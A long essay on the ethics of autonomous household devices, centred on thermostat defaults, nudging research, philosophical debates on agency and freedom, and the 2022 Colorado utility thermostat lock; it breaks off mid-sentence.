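# The ethics of autonomous devices that make choices on users' behalf

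## Devices that decide in the background, and the questions they raise

An ambient device is a machine in a person's surroundings, or on or in their body, that senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts with little or no prompting. Examples include learning thermostats, fall detectors, automated insulin pumps and software that reorders groceries. The ethical questions concern the choices these devices make for people, which are mostly small but sometimes significant.

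In an invented example, Marta lives in a flat with her father, who is eighty-one and spends his afternoons in an armchair in the back room. At three o'clock on a cold weekday, the thermostat lowers the heating to 16 °C because its sensor has detected no movement in the hall since noon. It raises the temperature again at half past five because Marta usually comes home at six. While she cooks, her phone sends a call from an unfamiliar number to voicemail. The caller is a nurse who wants to move her father's appointment to the next morning. When the milk runs low, the fridge orders it from a supermarket that charges forty cents more than the shop downstairs, and at nine the hall lamp dims.

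The lamp raises no ethical question worth discussing. The milk costs Marta a little money, and the fridge's maker may take a commission on the sale. The diverted call affects her father, who may miss a doctor, and the nurse, who never agreed to deal with a filter. The heating is the most serious case, because 16 °C is sensible economy in an empty flat but may endanger the health of a frail man who has sat still in it for hours. How much a decision matters therefore depends less on the kind of device than on what is at stake (health, money, privacy or freedom) and for whom. The person affected may have had no say. Marta is the owner, meaning that she controls the devices' accounts, and her father is a resident, meaning that he lives with what the devices decide.

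### From ubiquitous computing to the 2026 appliance

The idea is much older than the products. In 1991 the computer scientist Mark Weiser described a world with computers built into ordinary surroundings, which he called ubiquitous computing. He expected it to bring less strain and "fewer mental gymnastics", but nothing fundamentally new. The phrase "ambient intelligence" came out of workshops that the electronics company Philips commissioned in 1998 from Eli Zelkha and Brian Epstein of Palo Alto Ventures. Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, explains that ambient intelligence extended Weiser's idea with interfaces that build a profile of each user and adapt to the situation, so that the computer can act before anybody gives it a command.

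European policymakers took this up quickly. ISTAG, which advises the European Commission on information technology research, endorsed the vision in 1999. Two years later, the European Union made it the leading theme of its research in that field for 2002 to 2006, which made €3.7 billion available for work in the area. In 2001, ISTAG also published scenarios for life in 2010 and predicted that many of the applications could be on the market by then.

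Household devices in 2026 look plainer than those scenarios, but the principle is the same. The New Indian Express reported in March 2026 on air-conditioners that adjust cooling to room conditions and sleep cycles, refrigerators that change their cooling zones according to use, and washing machines that pick a cycle from the weight and type of fabric. A product manager in Bengaluru told the paper that he rarely touches his remote control any more. "It just figures it out," he said. These are manufacturers' claims and the impressions of a few satisfied users, so they are evidence of what companies sell and how some buyers feel about it, but not of how often the machines choose correctly.

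### From sensor to switch, and who gives the instructions

In *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, Loke (2019) lists the parts of such a device: sensors, some computing power, a network connection, and actuators, such as valves or locks, that change something in the physical world. These parts work in sequence. In Marta's flat, the device senses no movement in the hall for three hours, infers that the flat is empty, chooses 16 °C rather than 20 °C, and acts by closing the valve. The sensor reading was accurate, but the inference was wrong because her father was sitting in another room.

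It would be easy to treat this as a purely technical fault and buy a second sensor. But no set of sensors makes the inference certain, and the choosing step contains a value judgement that sensors cannot supply. Suppose the software puts the probability that the flat is empty at *p*. Lowering the heat saves an amount *s* if the flat is empty and does harm *h* if somebody is there. On a simple expected-value rule, the device should lower the heat when

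*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

At *p* = 0.9 the rule lowers the heating unless the harm is at least nine times the saving. Somebody therefore has to judge how bad an afternoon in the cold is for an old man compared with using a euro's worth of gas. Any threshold for treating a home as empty implies a value for *h*, even if the thermostat doesn't contain an explicit one. A designer who sets the threshold without considering the harm is still choosing that value, quite possibly with a healthy adult in mind.

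An instruction, in the broad sense, is any rule, goal or preference that governs how a device decides. It can be set in four ways. The maker can fix it, as with a minimum temperature that protects the pipes and can't be changed by anyone in the home. The maker can also make it a default, which applies unless someone changes it. The user can choose it, by typing in a schedule. Or the device can learn it from behaviour, as Marta's thermostat learned when she comes home. A thermostat normally has all four kinds.

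Johnny Søraker and Philip Brey classify devices in a similar way in the journal issue *Ethical Challenges of Ubiquitous Computing*, which Phillips and Wiegerling edited (2007). They separate pre-configured devices (a lamp that responds to a clap), user-configured ones (a phone on which the owner records voice commands) and user-adaptive ones (a bedroom that treats restless rolling in the morning as a sign that the sleeper will soon want coffee, an example borrowed from Weiser). Defaults deserve a separate category, which this scheme lacks, because responsibility for them is divided between the maker, who wrote them, and the user, who could have changed them. Studies of thermostats have found that many users never do. A designer who does not want to decide for people in this way can require an active choice, so that the device does not work until the person has picked a setting. This leaves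 the decision with the user, where it belongs, but it causes some irritation and does not guarantee that the person will think before picking.

Learned instructions rest on revealed preference, meaning what a person does rather than what the person says. Søraker and Brey object that a single piece of behaviour fits many desires. Somebody who reaches for a cup of coffee may want the coffee, but she may also want the cup, fear that a child will spill it, or believe that it holds tea. They report that nearly everyone in psychology and the philosophy of mind rejects the idea that behaviour alone reliably reveals desire. They also predict that people will adjust to the machine by acting in the clear, repetitive way that one uses to train a pet. Inference has improved a great deal since 2007, and more data narrows the possibilities, but inference still needs behaviour to learn from. Marta's father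 never touches the dial, which could mean that he is comfortable or that he does not know he may.

### The trouble with quiet devices

Ambient intelligence was meant to be unobtrusive from the start. In *Invisibility and the Meaning of Ambient Intelligence*, Crutzen (2006) observes that the idea includes the assumption that intelligent technology should disappear into the environment to make life easy. This raises an ethical problem, because people cannot contest a decision that nobody notices. Overriding a device means replacing its decision with one's own, and Marta cannot override the diversion of a call she never heard ring. Phillips and Wiegerling add that people who cannot engage with the way a system classifies them may gradually lose the skill of doing so and end up accepting its categories.

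There is also a real case for letting devices act without asking. Brey cites David Tennenhouse of Intel, who argued that in a home with hundreds of networked computers, a person who had to approve every step would become a glorified input/output device. Approving trivial things all day would not make that person free. For the same reason, Søraker and Brey doubt that a manual override solves much. Constant reconfiguring defeats the purpose of the device, and many people are unable or unwilling to do it, which gives more influence over a shared device to whoever in the household is good at changing its settings.

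Distinguishing between informing people and asking them resolves some of this conflict. A phone can divert a call silently and still list it where the owner will look that evening. A thermostat can ask once, at installation, whether anyone in the home sits still for long periods. It is harder to decide when to interrupt, because a device that interrupts people only for important matters has to determine what is important, and it may get that wrong too. The call filter, for example, could not tell the nurse from a salesman because both called from unfamiliar numbers.

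Owners report such worries when researchers ask. *Strangers in the Room* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of 120 smart device owners in the United Kingdom, twenty for each of six types including thermostats, speakers and security cameras, followed by interviews with fifteen people. The researchers sorted what people meant by "smart" into eight kinds of function and linked these to concerns about privacy, autonomy and the disruption of social order in the home. Because the sample was small and drawn from people who had already bought the devices, the study can identify concerns but cannot show how common they are.

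### Brey on gaining and losing freedom

Brey centres his analysis of ambient intelligence on a paradox: people are supposed to gain control over their surroundings by giving control away. He finds three ways they can gain it. The environment can respond with less effort from them, as when music starts at a snap of the fingers. It can give them personal and detailed information that helps them act well in it. It can also do what they want without their having to do anything.

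He sets four losses against these. A device may infer wrongly and do something unwanted. Even if it eventually does the right thing, having to correct a machine that supposedly understands her may impose work and some psychological pressure on the person. It may serve third parties. Brey imagines a car that won't open its door in a no-parking zone, and appliances that won't do anything an insurer considers too risky. Finally, others may use the data it gathers to gain power over the person.

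Brey relates this to Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, which is the absence of obstruction by others, and positive freedom, which is being one's own master, with thoughts and decisions of one's own. He swaps the two labels partway through his article, but his point is sound under Berlin's usage. A device reduces Marta's negative freedom when it obstructs her by acting against her wishes, and her positive freedom when it tells her what she wants and persuades her. A good device can also increase both freedoms. For example, it can increase her positive freedom by showing her something true about her own habits.

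Defenders reply that a well-designed system would nearly always be right, be easy to correct and keep third parties out. Brey doubts that such a system will appear. If the device guesses poorly, it will often act against the user. If it guesses very well, its reasoning may be too complex to explain, and a user whose fridge proposes two hundred bottles of Chardonnay must distrust either the machine or herself. The first half of this dilemma relied on the limits of artificial intelligence in 2006 and has weakened since. The second half assumes that the guesses are good, so better guessing does not weaken it, though a device that gave reasons the user could check would. Brey's commercial argument, that firms build these products partly to reach customers and sell them things, has held up best because it never depended on what the technology could do.

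Brey also notes that in most scenarios, each device has one user, who also owns it. Homes and offices are rarely like that. When several people share a heating system, he expects it to use a default setting or calculate a compromise, such as the mean of their preferences. If Marta wants 18 °C and her father wants 24 °C, the mean is 21 °C, which gives their wishes equal weight even though his may be a need.

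### Verbeek on people and things acting together

Brey separates the person from the device and asks which has control. Verbeek (2009), in *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, thinks this division is a mistake, because technology helps form the choices that people make. When an alarm in a nursing home signals that a resident may have fallen out of bed, the nurse still decides whether to go and look, but without the alarm she would not have faced that decision. Devices have no consciousness and cannot intend anything in the usual sense, but they do direct what people do, which is the literal meaning of the Latin *intendere*. This direction has an effect only in combination with the intentions of designers and users. Verbeek concludes that the one who acts is a hybrid of human and technology, and that agency is spread across both.

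Verbeek argues that if influence from things is unavoidable, freedom cannot mean the absence of influence. Following Michel Foucault, he takes it to be the ability to relate to influences and shape what they do to one's life. His evidence is a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg, where a system automatically held cars to the local speed limit. Most of the drivers came to like it and drove more calmly. A less generous reading is that they got used to the restriction, as people often do, and then said they did not mind it. The drivers also knew the system was there. A person can hardly develop a relation to an influence she has not noticed, so by Verbeek's own definition a hidden device threatens freedom more than a strict but visible one.

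An obvious objection to shared agency is that it blurs blame. If Marta and her phone diverted the call together, perhaps nobody in particular did. Two philosophers raised versions of this objection in a 2012 symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology*. Selinger introduced the symposium in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. Martin Peterson discussed Verbeek's example of a shooting, in which the gun and gunman have agency together while human responsibility supposedly remains intact. That gives one act two agents, the man and the man with the gun, and Peterson could see no advantage in the extra one. He added that Verbeek's criterion, shaping people's experience, would also cover the Matterhorn. Ibo van de Poel argued that Verbeek's reasoning involves a fallacy of division, because even if a person and a device have agency together, each part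 need not have it, just as a person can think but her leg cannot. Agency also normally brings responsibility, which Verbeek agrees devices cannot bear. Laws, too, shape conduct thoroughly, but nobody calls them agents.

Verbeek answered that he had never treated things as moral agents on their own, and that human beings are not moral agents on their own either. His main example is obstetric ultrasound. Expectant parents who learn of a serious disease from a scan now have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The inventors' intentions can't explain this, because nobody developed ultrasound to change abortion practice. He argued that seeing such effects makes people more responsible, because designers can then anticipate them and users can take a position on them.

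This refutes the charge that he lets people off. But while it holds both the engineer who wrote the call filter and Marta, who left it on, responsible, it doesn't explain how much responsibility each bears. Van de Poel accepted most of Verbeek's practical advice but refused to describe devices as having agency. His position, that devices shape what people do and people answer for it, seems simpler. There is a further dispute about whether some harms leave no one who can fairly be blamed, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

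### Autonomy, blame and payment

Much confusion in this field comes from the two meanings of "autonomy". A person's autonomy is the capacity to form their own goals and values and act on them, while a machine's autonomy is only its ability to operate without supervision. Giving a machine more autonomy does not automatically leave a person with less. A heating system that runs unattended for months on a schedule the resident chose does not reduce her autonomy, but a mechanical dial inside a landlord's locked box does, even though the dial has no autonomy itself.

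Paternalism interferes with a person's autonomy by overruling or steering their choice for their own good. A fridge that hides the butter to protect its owner's arteries would be paternalistic. The landlord who locks the dial is not, because he does it to save money. Verbeek wants designers to take moral effects seriously, but he recognises the risk of paternalism. Technology that discourages smoking or rich food implies that a longer, healthier life is worth more than a shorter, more enjoyable one, and liberal democracies usually leave that judgement to individuals.

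Causation, moral responsibility and liability are also distinct. Verbeek points out that a person can cause harm without being morally responsible for it, for example by accident or under coercion. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can exist without blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury caused by a defective sensor even if no one in the company was careless. Blame does not depend on liability either, since a son who keeps his mother's flat cold out of spite deserves blame whether or not a court would award her money.

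Every device that makes decisions in the background, from a thermostat to an implanted defibrillator, raises three questions. How does it decide what to do based on what it senses? Who is morally and legally responsible for that decision? And how should people choose its defaults and other instructions, given that the people who choose them often won't live with the result?

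## Thermostat defaults: how a preset shapes what a household gets

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target, called the setpoint, and runs the heating or cooling until the two match. The ethical questions are mostly about who chose the setpoint and whether the people in the room ever changed it. Many of these devices log every change, so economists can measure how far a preset determines the temperature people live in, how much energy it saves, and whose comfort it reduces.

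### A colder preset in an office

The simplest test took place in an office building of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (2013), Brown, Johnstone and colleagues randomly changed the default on office thermostats during the winter heating season and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1 °C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38 °C on average. It would have fallen by the full degree if nobody had touched the controls, so employees undid somewhat more than half of the change. Brown and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of the effect, or about a quarter of a degree, to the occupants' own behaviour, though that share is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.044).

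The settings people chose fell less when the researchers lowered the default by 2 °C than when they lowered it by 1 °C. A likely reason is that people who feel slightly cool put up with it, while people who feel cold go to the thermostat and set the temperature they want. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the trial also followed the default less. The OECD's working paper on the same trial reports no difference in pattern between shared and single offices, which is a little surprising, since sharing a room usually makes people more hesitant to adjust the heating.

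The study covered one building over six weeks. Office workers do not normally pay for the heat they use, so the result shows whether people keep a preset or change it for comfort when cost is not a factor.

### An automatic feature in Ontario

Most households in Ontario have been on a time-of-use tariff by default since 2012, which means they pay more for electricity at busy hours unless they opt out. For *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (2025), Blonz, Palmer and colleagues worked with the thermostat maker Ecobee when it released software that responds to these prices. In summer the software cools the house a little before the price goes up, then lets it grow warmer during the most expensive hours, from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. A slider from 1 to 5 controls how much the software adjusts the temperature. At 1 it does nothing, and the higher settings raise the target temperature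 by between 1 and 4 °F (0.6 to 2.2 °C). Customers saw the slider during set-up, with 4 already selected.

The researchers could not make anybody use the feature, so they randomised who was invited to use it. On 6 August 2019 Ecobee invited one group of existing customers by email and phone notification and did not invite a control group. The analysis covers 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the invited group. About four in five invited households signed up for the wider software package, but only 367 had the price feature running, because it also required their electricity company and tariff, which many did not supply. To estimate the feature's effect in the homes where it ran, the researchers compared the whole invited group with the control group, then scaled up the difference to account for households that never activated it.

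In those homes the target temperature in the expensive hours rose by 1.68 °F (0.9 °C) on average. The air conditioner's compressor ran 7.3 fewer minutes per hour than the control group's average of 8.25 minutes, a fall of 88 per cent, or about 44 minutes over the six hours. The household saved between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day, or C$20 to C$27 over a summer. This is very little for one family, but Blonz and colleagues calculate that if Ontario fitted 100,000 homes with such thermostats and 24 per cent of them activated the feature, late-afternoon demand would fall by 8 to 11 megawatts, roughly a quarter of what a small gas plant produces at peak times.

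To measure the cost in comfort, they defined discomfort in a given hour as

discomfort = average of |*T* − *T*\*| × *M*

where *T* is the indoor temperature, *T*\* is the temperature the household prefers, and *M* is 1 if a sensor detected motion during that hour and 0 if not. They took *T*\* from the household's own settings in July, before the invitation, at the same hour and day of the week. A household that prefers 72 °F and spends an hour at 74 °F with somebody moving about scores 2 for that hour.

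Across all the homes that ran the feature, discomfort in the expensive hours rose by 0.20 to 0.25 °F. The third of households who were most often at home in the daytime were 0.5 to 0.6 °F further from their preferred temperature between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with hourly estimates of up to about 1 °F at peak times. The other two thirds showed no significant change. Everybody saved about the same amount of money, but the people who were at home had to be warmer than they liked to save it. The study does not report who stays at home on a weekday in August, but retired people, the sick and parents of small children presumably make up a good part of the group.

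Half a degree Fahrenheit is not much, and most people would accept it for the sake of the grid. The way discomfort is measured is more worrying, because an hour without detected motion counts as an hour without discomfort. Marta's father, sitting still in his armchair, would have scored zero all afternoon. The preferred temperature is also taken to be whatever the household's thermostat was set to in July, which may reflect the wishes of the person with the app rather than his. Blonz and colleagues acknowledge that counting only hours with motion makes the finding about who bears the discomfort "somewhat mechanical".

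People seldom intervened. Across the sample, households turned the temperature down by hand during the expensive hours on about 5 per cent of summer days, and on just over 6 per cent of days hotter than 80 °F (27 °C). Most households (1,649 of the 2,133) did so at least once, and each override cancelled the feature's effect on the setpoint while it lasted. Some 72 per cent of users left the slider where they had first set it. Of the 318 who changed it, 45 per cent moved it up, towards more saving. Only 76 of the 1,151 users turned it down to 1, though another hundred had chosen 1 at the start.

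Blonz and colleagues conclude that customers accept a little discomfort for a little money, and argue that inertia cannot be the whole explanation because people overrode the device when they got hot. This argument is convincing for the temperature on a given afternoon but less so for the slider, whose average setting stayed just below the preset of 4 for six months. One would expect this whether 4 suited people or they never thought about the setting again. To find out which, Ecobee would have had to give some randomly chosen customers a preset of 2 or 3.

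### No saving in California

An earlier pair of experiments tested whether fitting a smart thermostat saves energy at all. In the working paper *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered at shopping malls, markets and festivals. They offered a random half a free Honeywell thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept what they had. Installers fitted the thermostat in 73 per cent of the homes offered one. The researchers had meter readings for the 18 months from July 2012 to December 2013.

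Engineering models predicted savings of 1.3 per cent on electricity and 4.0 per cent on gas, and manufacturers advertised much larger savings on heating and cooling costs. In the trial, electricity use fell by 0.09 per cent and gas use rose by 1.70 per cent, neither of which differs significantly from zero. The gas estimate is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving, but the trial could easily have missed a real electricity saving of 1.3 per cent, because the standard error of that estimate is almost 2 per cent of average consumption.

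According to logs from 372 of the thermostats, nearly everyone programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation, and the typical schedule was close to what the US Department of Energy advises. But people overrode their settings 1.7 times a day on average, mostly for more heat in winter and more cooling in summer. Households that programmed more setpoints than the median used about 8 per cent less gas than the control group, which is near the savings that engineers promised. This comparison is not experimental, and careful people may both programme more setpoints and use less gas. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading it as cause and effect. They also could not see how the control group used its old thermostats. Overriding is the most plausible explanation for the missing savings, but the trial did not test it directly.

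The vocabulary of this literature deserves some suspicion, too. The paper's title calls human behaviour a peril, and its text describes users as undoing the device's benefits. But someone who turns up the heating because she is cold is using the thermostat correctly. Calling this non-compliance assumes that the thermostat's purpose is to save energy.

### Why the two results differ

The Ontario and California studies compared different things, so their seemingly contradictory findings don't show that one set of users behaved better than the other. The California study compared smart thermostats with old ones. In Ontario, every household had owned a smart thermostat for at least a year, and the experiment measured the effect of adding one automatic feature. A smart thermostat may save nothing by itself and still be useful for running such a feature.

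Prices matter as well. More than 90 per cent of the Californian households paid a tiered tariff, in which the price depends on how much a household has used and not on the time of day, so a thermostat had no expensive hours to avoid. Ontario had six expensive hours every weekday. The outcomes differed accordingly. The Californian outcome was total electricity and gas use across all seasons, and the Ontario outcome was air conditioning use on summer weekdays. Californians also had to write and keep to an economical schedule themselves, while the Ontario software adjusted the existing schedule automatically every day, so a household that did nothing got the saving.

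The override figures (1.7 a day against 5 per cent of days) are not directly comparable. Brandon and colleagues counted every temporary change, at any hour and in either direction, and most of their logs come from autumn and winter. Blonz and colleagues counted days on which somebody turned the cooling up during six particular hours, and excluded days when a manual setting was already in force at 10 a.m. Some of the difference is surely real, but how much is unknown.

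In California, homes with a smart thermostat used about 4 per cent less electricity on the 18 days when the utility issued a peak alert, although alerts from the state's grid operator had no detectable effect. This is only a hint, but it agrees with the evidence from Ontario. Users TCP's *Improving uptake of smart thermostats (CA)* (2024), the report of a trial with the Ontario utility Hydro One, concludes that thermostat programmes reliably shift consumption away from peak times when the utility calls an event. Automation seems to work for short, well-defined periods, but the evidence that it lowers consumption all year round is much weaker.

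### Why people leave a setting alone

The most obvious reason people keep a default is the effort of changing it, and even a tiny effort has some effect. In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues ran a large randomised trial in which an electricity company offered some households time-based pricing and enrolled others automatically, with the right to leave. Far more of the second group ended up on the tariff, although leaving took only a phone call or a visit to a website. The households saved only about two US dollars a month, so it was quite reasonable not to think about the choice.

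Inattention can govern decisions that people make many times a day. In *Can Indifference Make the World Greener?*, Egebark and Ekström (2013) describe a large Swedish university that changed its printers' default from single-sided to double-sided. Daily paper consumption fell by 15 per cent and was still down after six months. They estimate that the default alone determines about a third of all printing. Few people can have had a considered reason to change how they printed just because the default changed.

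People may also take a preset as advice. *Defaults are not always the silver bullet*, a trade-press article from Research Live, lists this among the conditions in which defaults work best, along with complicated or boring decisions and the lack of a clear preference. This is plausible for a thermostat, since somebody who sees a slider already at 4 could well suppose that engineers tested it and found 4 to be right.

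The last explanation is more troubling, because some people do not know that they have a choice. *Nudgeable, to a degree* (2025) reports a field experiment in 566 dormitory rooms at the University of Delaware, in which researchers varied both the default temperature and how often the thermostat returned to it. The default had an effect in every version. In a survey afterwards, the main reasons were the effort of changing the setting repeatedly, concern for other people's comfort, and poor understanding of how the thermostat worked. Some students kept the default because they believed they could not change it. On average, residents felt neutral or slightly positive about the experiment. A supplementary trial found that more efficient winter setpoints cut the heating units' energy use by about 28 per cent, and that restoring the default every week saved a further 9 per cent. The researchers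 still describe the effect on welfare as unclear, and they are right to, since a student who stays cold because she believes she cannot change the setting has not accepted it.

Researchers disagree about how strong default effects are in general. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Effects were bigger where people read the default as a recommendation and smaller in environmental decisions. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, found a similar effect for defaults, 0.62, and an average of 0.43 across all the techniques they reviewed. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed Mertens and colleagues' data in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. After they corrected for journals' tendency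 to publish successful trials more readily than failures, the overall average fell to 0.04. The corrected evidence was inconclusive for the group of techniques that includes defaults.

The correction gives good reason to distrust the averages, but little reason to think that defaults do nothing. Results vary enormously between studies, and in the field trials described here the effect ranged from about a third of printing decisions to the great majority of tariff enrolments. A thermostat designer therefore learns little from a single number for "the default effect", and more from asking which of the explanations applies to her own users, since each calls for a different remedy. If changing the preset takes too much effort, users need an easier control. If they aren't paying attention to it, they need an occasional reminder. If they read the preset as advice, the advice should be good, and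 if they think they can't change it, somebody has to tell them that they can.

### Sunstein's case, and the charge of manipulation

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with the economist Richard Thaler, has defended defaults for many years. He argues that a device must have some initial setting, so it is pointless to object that a default influences people. A good default saves users time and attention, and anyone who dislikes it can change it. Sunstein prefers to make people choose for themselves when they differ a great deal and know their own situation well, or when there is reason to distrust whoever sets the default. When a choice harms others, as heavy use of electricity does through pollution, he thinks a default may take that harm into account, provided that the designer also considers the burden on users, especially poor ones.

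A thermostat must leave the factory with some preset temperature, unless the maker requires users to choose one, but it does not follow that the maker may pick that temperature in order to steer people. Hausman and Welch (2010) object to such steering in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*. If a designer gets a result by relying on people's inattention when she could have given them reasons, they have less control over their own decision, even though every option remains open. Bovens (2009) observes in *The Ethics of Nudge* that such techniques tend to work best when people are unaware of them, which is an uncomfortable feature for a policy to have.

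Experiments can test whether defaults work only when people are unaware of them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told participants in an experiment on end-of-life care that their form had a default intended to influence their choice. The default still worked about as well. If that holds for thermostats, a company loses very little by disclosing its defaults, and it is hard to think of a respectable reason not to. Ecobee could explain next to the slider that 4 is the preset, that it makes the house warmer in the afternoon, and that this matters mainly to people who are home then.

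Disclosure does not resolve every objection to a default. When people understand a default but can't be bothered to change it, keeping it seems harmless enough if the stakes are twenty-five cents and half a degree. When residents keep it because they believe the dial is locked, the default has the same effect as a lie, whatever its designer intended. The opt-out that Sunstein relies on to protect freedom protects only the people who know about it and can use it.

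### Five households and one preset

Suppose a manufacturer must choose a single winter default for five households, each with its own thermostat. The households want 18, 19, 20, 21 and 24 °C. A household's loss is the square of the gap between the temperature it wants and the one it gets, so being 2 °C out is four times as bad as being 1 °C out. Overriding the default takes trouble and attention, which count as a loss of 4. A household will therefore override only when the gap is more than 2 °C.

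The mean of the five wishes is 20.4 °C, and it looks like the fair compromise. It is not the best default, as the losses show:

| Household wants | Default 19.5, override possible | Default 20.4, override possible | Default 19.5, no override | Default 20.4, no override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 2.25 | 4.00 (overrides) | 2.25 | 5.76 |
| 19 °C | 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.25 | 1.96 |
| 20 °C | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
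| 21 °C | 2.25 | 0.36 | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 24 °C | 4.00 (overrides) | 4.00 (overrides) | 20.25 | 12.96 |
| **Total** | **9.00** | **10.48** | **25.25** | **21.20** |

If households can override the preset, the one that wants 24 °C will change the setting under either default. Moving the preset towards 24 °C is therefore pointless, and the best single preset is 19.5 °C, the mean of what the other four want. If households can't override it, the fifth is stuck with the preset and its loss counts in full, so the mean of all five wishes gives the lowest total loss.

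*Choosing what most people want* is impossible here because no two households want the same temperature. The nearest substitute is the median, 20 °C, which would beat any other temperature in a head-to-head vote. Its total loss is 10.0 with overriding and 22.0 without, second-best in both cases. Its advantage is that a company can find it with a survey and explain it in one sentence.

*Choosing what informed users would want* corrects for mistakes. The first household may be asking for 18 °C because it overestimates its heating bill, and would ask for 19 °C if it knew the true cost. The best preset then rises to 19.75 °C. This approach is close to Sunstein's own test and is probably the right ideal, but it leaves a designer a lot of room to attribute her own preferences to informed users. Evidence from users who have thought about their settings would help, though they may differ from those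 who have not. The OECD employees who adjusted their thermostats most also followed the default least.

*Choosing what is best for others* would lower the preset to save fuel. If the manufacturer lowers it from 19.5 to 19 °C, four homes become cooler and the average temperature across the five falls from 20.4 to 20.0 °C. This assumes that the household wanting 21 °C, for which overriding is now exactly as bad as staying, keeps the preset. Lowering the preset to 18.5 °C makes that household override it, and the average rises to 20.1 °C. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in the OECD building, which means that setting a green default too low undoes some of the saving. In the Hydro One trial, Users TCP found that messages about financial rewards recruited more customers than messages about the environment, which suggests that a company should not simply assume its users have consented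 to being cold for the climate's sake.

*A personalised default* would give each household its own starting point, based on what the company knows about it. Perfect guesses would bring the loss to zero. If every guess is off by 1 °C, the total loss is 5, well below the single preset's 9, but at 1.5 °C it rises to 11.25 and the single preset does better. The company also has to collect data on each household, and a thermostat that learns keeps collecting it for as long as it is installed.

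*An active choice* gives everyone the right temperature but makes everyone choose. If choosing at set-up is as much trouble as overriding later, the total is 20, far worse than a sensible default. Active choice does better only if the trouble of choosing is less than 1.8 per household. That seems achievable for a question such as "What temperature do you like?" It clearly was not for the tariff question in Ontario, since so many of the people who had agreed to the software never got the price feature to run. Active choice also consults only the person present at set-up, usually the owner. A lodger or an elderly parent still gets a default, chosen by someone else in the house.

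All of these totals treat the override as equally easy for everyone, which is the least realistic part of the example. Suppose the person who wants 24 °C is frail and cannot work the controls, while the other four can. A preset of 19.5 °C now gives a total loss of 25.25, of which 20.25 is hers because she has to sit in the cold. The best default becomes 24 °C, which the other four each override at a loss of 4, for a total of 16. The exact figure depends on invented numbers, and heating four homes to 24 °C until somebody turns them down would waste gas. But a single preset that has to serve everyone should still lean towards the people who cannot change it, which goes against the habit of designing for the typical user. When a utility removes the override in an emergency, nobody can change the preset, and one that was safe only because people could override it may no longer be safe.

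## The Colorado thermostat lock of August 2022

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity company, raised the temperature setting on about 22,000 home thermostats and for several hours stopped the people in those homes from lowering it. The households had joined AC Rewards, a programme that pays customers to let Xcel reduce their air conditioning when demand is high. Members had always been able to refuse these reductions before that day.

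### A hot afternoon without an override

In an ordinary "event", Xcel sends a signal over the internet that raises the thermostat's setpoint. The consultancy Guidehouse, which evaluated the programme in a report attached to Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), counted 15 events in the summer of 2020. Each raised the setpoint by 4 °F (2.2 °C) for four or six hours, after two hours of extra cooling. A member who got too warm could turn the temperature back down, which ended the event in that home.

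On 30 August the temperature around Denver was above 90 °F (32 °C) and air conditioners were running hard when Comanche 3, a coal-fired unit in Pueblo, failed. An Xcel vice-president told CPR News (2022) that the unit "went down quickly". Xcel declared an energy emergency and, for the first time in its thermostat programme's six years, prevented members from overriding the temperature it set. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Dozens of customers complained on social media, some reporting indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). Members received a $100 credit for joining and another $25 a year.

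Nobody verified the 88 °F reports, but they could be accurate. A house can get that hot with its thermostat at 79 °F if the air conditioner is too weak or is not allowed to run. Xcel Energy's terms for Minnesota customers, which it filed with South Dakota's regulator in 2019, allow it either to raise the setpoint or to switch the compressor off and on, for example every 15 minutes, which can let a room warm well past the setpoint. When a power plant fails suddenly, there is also little time to cool houses beforehand, so an emergency event is likely to feel hotter than the planned events members were used to.

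### The utility's case, in megawatts

Emmett Romine, another Xcel vice-president, told Denver7 that customers had chosen a voluntary programme for the incentives and had agreed to give up some control. He argued that a short period of discomfort helps everybody. The physics of the grid supports his argument, because supply and demand must match at every moment, and if supply falls short the operator must cut some customers off. A blackout stops air conditioning altogether, along with fridges and medical equipment. About 1 per cent of Americans use medical equipment that depends on electricity, according to CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out*, and they are much safer in a warm house than in a blackout.

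Customers might also all opt out at once, and a reserve that may disappear on the hottest afternoon of the year is of little use to a grid planner. When South Dakota's regulator asked about this, Xcel Energy replied in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that it could call mandatory events, with no opt-out, if the regional grid operator required them.

How much electricity did removing the override save? Xcel Energy's *Community Energy Report* for Denver lists 3,412 households in the programme in 2021 with 4,538 kW of available capacity, or 1.33 kW each. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* puts Colorado membership at 22,190, which gives about 29.5 MW, or 4 per cent of the 750 MW that Comanche 3 can produce. But Xcel would have had most of that without a lock. In Guidehouse's surveys after three events in 2020, about 20 per cent of respondents said they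 had opted out. If the same share had done so on 30 August, the lock itself saved

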